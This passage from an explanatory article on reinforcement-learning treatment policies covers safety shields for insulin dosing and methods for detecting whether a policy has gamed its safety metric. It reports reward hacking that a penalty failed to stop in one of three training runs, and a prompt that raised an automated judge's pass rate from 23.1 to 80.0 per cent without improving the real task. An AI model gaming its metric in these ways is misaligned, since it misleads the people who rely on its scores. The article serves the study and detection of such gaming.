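4. If no forecast looks unsafe, leave the policy's choices unchanged.

A separate rule discourages larger insulin doses whenever blood sugar is between 70 and 180. The penalties cut a penalized action's odds by a factor of at least 148 but don't forbid it. The table gives the percentage-point gain in time in range for constrained policy optimization (CPO), the Lagrangian method PPO-Lag, and the average of all eight algorithms.

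| | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| Average of eight | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The 13-to-14-point gains for these two strong algorithms therefore apply to only one of the three treatment groups. For type 2 patients without a pump, blood sugar also became more variable under three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues think this is because rescue carbohydrate raises blood sugar suddenly. The shield did little for the algorithm that had failed in training, because the shield can only adjust the policy's choices.

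Kwon and colleagues prove that an approved action keeps blood sugar at 70 mg/dL or above with probability 1 − α if the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α. They chose the 10-point margin because it is about twice the forecasting model's typical error of 4.4. In a separate test by patient group, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, so a 10-point margin gives those children little assurance.

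### A shield that overtreats

Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler shield, modelled on the safety features of insulin pumps. When blood sugar is below 70 mg/dL, the shield forces rescue carbohydrate. It blocks insulin when blood sugar is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a dose of insulin unless enough is still active in the body. These are the results for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes.

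| | No shield | Rule-based shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High blood sugar events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Overall risk index (lower is better) | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

Anyone who counted only low blood sugar would choose the rule-based shield, even though it had the highest overall risk. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which the shield's insulin corrections overshoot, blood sugar falls too low, and the rescue carbohydrate raises it again.

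The predictive shield had a similar problem near the lower threshold. When blood sugar was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, small amounts of noise could change the forecasts enough to trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections, such as frequent advice to take rescue carbohydrate. The shield's threshold of 80 mg/dL may have made this worse, because even a forecast that a patient at 75 will stay there counts as unsafe.

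Kwon and colleagues solved this by switching off the predictive checks between 60 and 80, which leaves most decisions in that range to the policy the shield was meant to check. Below 70, the simulator itself rejects insulin. Between 70 and 80, the shield's only remaining protection is its rule against larger doses, so a patient at 75 whose blood sugar is falling could still receive a small dose without any forecast, and the guarantee doesn't cover these decisions.

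Here the safety shield itself caused overtreatment by giving patients rescue carbohydrate they didn't need. To detect this, the designers would have to record both blood sugar and how often the shield intervenes.

### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case optimisation near a reference policy | A minimum for the true reward, relative to the reference policy | The correlation is right, and the agent stays where the reference policy has been |
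| Guardian | Familiar conditions and treatments for a set number of steps, with high probability | The records are plentiful, and the state includes what matters |
| Holding scores at proxy points | None about true quality | Designers can sometimes measure true quality |
| Predictive shield | A set probability that an approved action avoids low blood sugar | Forecasts are rarely too high by more than the margin |

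Of these guarantees, only the one for worst-case optimisation covers harms that nobody has listed, because the true reward includes those harms. The guardian's guarantee is about familiarity, so it is useful only to the extent that doctors' practice is good. A shield needs a separate forecast for each harm, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate even the blood sugar forecast.

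Designers could combine a shield with a policy kept near doctors' practice. But the shield would change some of the policy's actions, so a guarantee proved for the policy alone might not apply to the combined system. The designers would have to measure the divergence from doctors' practice again with the shield switched on.

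## Testing whether a policy has gamed its safety metric

A good reading on the safety metric can't show that a remedy worked, because a policy that games the metric also produces good readings. Designers need other comparisons, and can start with those that require the least data.

### Comparing actions with and without the safety term

Designers can train the policy twice, once with the penalty or limit and once without, and compare what the two versions do with the same patients or requests. The comparison needs no data on outcomes. If the metric counts only low blood pressure, gaming should lead the version trained with the penalty or limit to choose higher doses, although better treatment could also involve higher doses.

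*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a related check on a dispatch system. Before deployment, the system's developers changed the reward weights and confirmed that its choices moved in the intended direction and that it didn't choose the same action every time.

The two versions should differ only in the safety term, since other design choices also change how much an agent treats. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained an agent that could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube. It did so noticeably more often than doctors, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared when the researchers also let it give fluids and vasopressors.

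The two versions may also differ by chance. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the step that groups patients. The later runs agreed with the first on 26 per cent of treatment choices. Designers should therefore repeat the training without the safety term to see how much the actions vary by chance.

Evaluators should also compare actions separately for each type of patient. A policy that moved high doses from the sickest patients to the healthiest could leave the overall distribution of doses unchanged.

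### Varying the penalty weight

The next step is to train the policy at several penalty weights or limits, and to plot the counted harm beside at least one harm kept out of training. (For a learned safety score, the passed-harm rate can serve as the held-out harm, but the gate-pass rate can't.) In the vasopressor example with doses from 0 to 4, the results would be:

| Penalty weight | Dose | Low pressure (counted) | Drug harm (held out) | Drug harm added per unit of low pressure removed |
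|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 6.4 |

The counted harm falls in every row. Both harms are on the same scale, so the last column shows that increasing the dose beyond 2 does more harm than it prevents. Real harms rarely share a scale, so clinicians would have to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid the other, preferably before seeing the results.

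Each setting needs several training runs. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports three runs that differed only in their random seed. A direct penalty kept reward hacking low in two of them but failed in the third, so a team that trained only once would probably have concluded that the penalty worked.

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) ranks evidence about treatment policies on six rungs, from a sound formulation of the problem to monitoring after deployment. Zhao advises researchers to make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with the specification and hasn't identified a best policy.

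When people disagree about how to weigh outcomes, Zhao recommends reporting the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which improving one outcome would make another worse. All five doses in the table are on the frontier for the two harms, so a person still has to choose between them.

Zhao also warns against encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an optimised policy can still violate them when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Suppose an agent gains 100 points if the patient survives, loses 100 if the patient dies, and loses 50 for giving a drug to which the patient is allergic. It will give the drug whenever it predicts that doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points, and that prediction may be wrong. Removing the drug from the agent's options for that patient prevents this.

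### Scoring every policy on the same measure

Designers should then compare all the policies on a measure that none of them trained on. Festor and colleagues scored each policy on its own reward, so their values of 99.5 and 90 weren't comparable.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) held back such a measure. They simulated men with advanced prostate cancer taking abiraterone. Continuous treatment suppresses the drug-sensitive cells and lets resistant ones take over, so doctors have tried pausing it. An existing rule, AT50, stops the drug when a blood marker of tumour size falls below half its starting value and restarts it when the marker returns to the starting value.

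Xie and colleagues trained an agent to decide each month whether to treat. Its reward was the number of months before progression, which they defined as the tumour growing 20 per cent larger than at the start. They counted a patient as harmed if progression came more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment, but they didn't penalise such harm in training.

| | Average months before progression | Patients harmed | Months on the drug |
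|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | – | 100% |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| Learned policy | 50.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |

The learned policy did better than AT50 on both its reward and the held-out harm, so this comparison gives no sign of gaming. AT50 nearly doubled the average time before progression compared with continuous treatment, but it harmed more than a quarter of patients.

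Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising score combined with falling independent performance as a working signal of over-optimisation. This signal can miss cases where independent performance stays flat. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. Wahi also cautions that the independent measure, whether tests or expert review, is imperfect.

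### Reporting risk groups separately

An average can hide harm to a small group, as it did with two high-risk patients among Murphy and Saenz's 60. Xie and colleagues divided their simulated patients into thirds by the share of resistant cells at the start. AT50 harmed 39.9 per cent of patients in the third with the lowest share and 10.8 per cent in the third with the highest. The learned policy harmed at most 0.4 per cent of any third.

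Checking only the patients with the most resistant cells, who had the worst outlook, would have missed most of the harm from AT50. Checking the average time before progression would also have missed it, because AT50 improved that average in all three groups. Designers need to report the harm rate within each group as well as the average outcome.

### Comparing with trivial policies

Designers should also run policies that require no learning, such as giving everyone the maximum dose, treating no one or refusing every request. If one of these matches the trained policy on the safety metric, the metric alone can't show that the trained policy is any good. If it also matches the trained policy on the held-out measures, either training has added little or those measures are inadequate too.

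Xie and colleagues found a tie of this kind when they tried another definition of progression, which counted tumour growth only while the patient was taking the drug. Under that definition, withholding the drug whenever the trial's rules allowed it gave an average of 53.79 months, the same as all three policies trained under it, while AT50 scored 52.60. Because growth during a pause didn't count, an agent could match the trained policies by ignoring the patient except when the rules forced it to treat. For their main results, Xie and colleagues used the stricter definition, which also counted growth during pauses.

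### Gaming, trade-offs, error and new populations

Suppose the safety metric improves and a held-out harm rises. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gaming | The pattern recurs across training runs and appears in the training population, and the held-out harm exceeds what the designers wanted to allow |
| Chosen trade-off | The pattern is the same, but the designers had already decided to accept that much of the held-out harm |
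| Random error | The pattern disappears with more training runs or more test cases |
| Failure on a new population | The held-out harm is low in the training population and rises only when patients or conditions change |

Gaming and a chosen trade-off can produce identical data, so before training the policy, designers need to write down how much of each held-out harm they will accept. Otherwise they can call any result a trade-off afterwards.

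Xie and colleagues' learned policy failed under new conditions. When they added random errors of up to about 20 per cent to the blood marker, the share of patients harmed rose from 0.2 per cent with an accurate marker to 14.4 per cent. Training a policy with these errors reduced the share to 2.0 per cent.

The errors also weakened a hard rule from Xie and colleagues, which required the agent to give the drug once the marker returned to its starting value. A reading that was too low could delay the restart until after the tumour had progressed.

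### How many clean cases are enough

A test that finds no failures can still leave a high failure rate possible. If a policy fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

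The approximation is good unless *n* is small. The table uses the exact formula.

| Cases with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 cases with no failures. If one case fails, the same bound requires about 470 cases in total.

Treating two high-risk patients correctly is almost no evidence that a policy is safe. Xie and colleagues' learned policy harmed none of the 32 simulated patients they had fitted to individual clinical records, but that result alone is consistent with a harm rate of up to 9 per cent. Their 1,000 other simulated patients give a much tighter estimate.

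The requirement applies to each group separately. If one patient in 30 is high-risk, designers need about 9,000 patients to get 300 high-risk ones. The cases must also be independent, so 300 decisions about the same ten patients would not meet the requirement.

Detecting an increase takes still more data. If a safety penalty raises the rate of a held-out harm from 1 to 2 per cent, designers need about 2,300 cases per policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

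### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Researchers often can't try a new treatment policy on patients, so they estimate its effects from records of what doctors did. This is called off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step *t*, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, such as survival or a held-out harm. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's advice get more weight.

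If the new policy always recommends exactly one treatment, a patient's weight is zero if the doctor chose a different treatment even once. If doctors agree with the policy on 70 per cent of decisions, independently each time, about 24 per cent of patients with four decisions would have a nonzero weight, but only about 1 per cent of patients with 13 decisions would.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, of whom only 25, on average, had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each condition matched only 167 patients. If none of the 25 had suffered gut damage, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, and that bound assumes they were typical patients.

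The same method can make withholding treatment look effective. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform both the doctors and the learned policy. The estimate for never treating used only patients who had received neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

Critics had found a similar result and suspected that it also explained the AI Clinician's high score. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor on average than doctors gave, so its score couldn't come mainly from untreated patients. This is a good use of action distributions, but it rules out only one source of bias. The patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice could still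 have been unusual in other ways, such as having short stays.

Researchers can check how many patients an estimate depends on by calculating its effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 because a single patient had almost all the weight.

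A simpler check is to plot death rates against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave, but this can make a bad policy look good. Deaths are often lowest where the two doses agree, and Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a random policy and for a policy of never treating. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so deaths rise with the gap even when the policy's advice is worthless.

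### When a safety penalty makes the estimate look better

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for preventing further strokes, using the records of 44,894 patients. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of only about 94, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. This method uses all the records, but the model can be wrong about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

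| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| With the penalty, adjusted for initial severity | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

The penalty for early worsening made the policy look better and the evidence for it look stronger. But when Rhee subtracted the outcome a model predicted using each patient's condition before treatment, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

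Subtracting such a prediction changes every policy's true value by the same amount, much as potential-based shaping does, so by itself it shouldn't change the true gain. The fall therefore suggests that much of the original estimate was bias. But the adjusted reward also left out a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may explain some of the fall.

Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate where possible, along with the effective sample size and simple baselines, but warns that estimates can agree because they share a false assumption. Further evidence has to come from current patients. A silent trial, in which nobody follows the policy's recommendations, shows what the policy would advise, but only a controlled trial can show how following that advice affects patients.

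### Harms that nobody measured

These tests can find only harms that someone chose to measure. If no one records signs of gut damage, the vasopressor policy will pass at every penalty weight, in every risk group and with any number of patients.

Xie and colleagues' learned policy may cause unmeasured harm of this kind. It gave about as much abiraterone as AT50 but split it into an average of 12.9 courses instead of 6.2. If frequent stopping and starting harmed patients in a way the tumour model leaves out, neither the time before progression nor the harm rate would reflect it.

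Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians examine where a policy's advice differs from what doctors did, and whether the reasons for the difference make sense. A clinician who saw the extra courses might ask how they affect patients, and the designers could then measure those effects.
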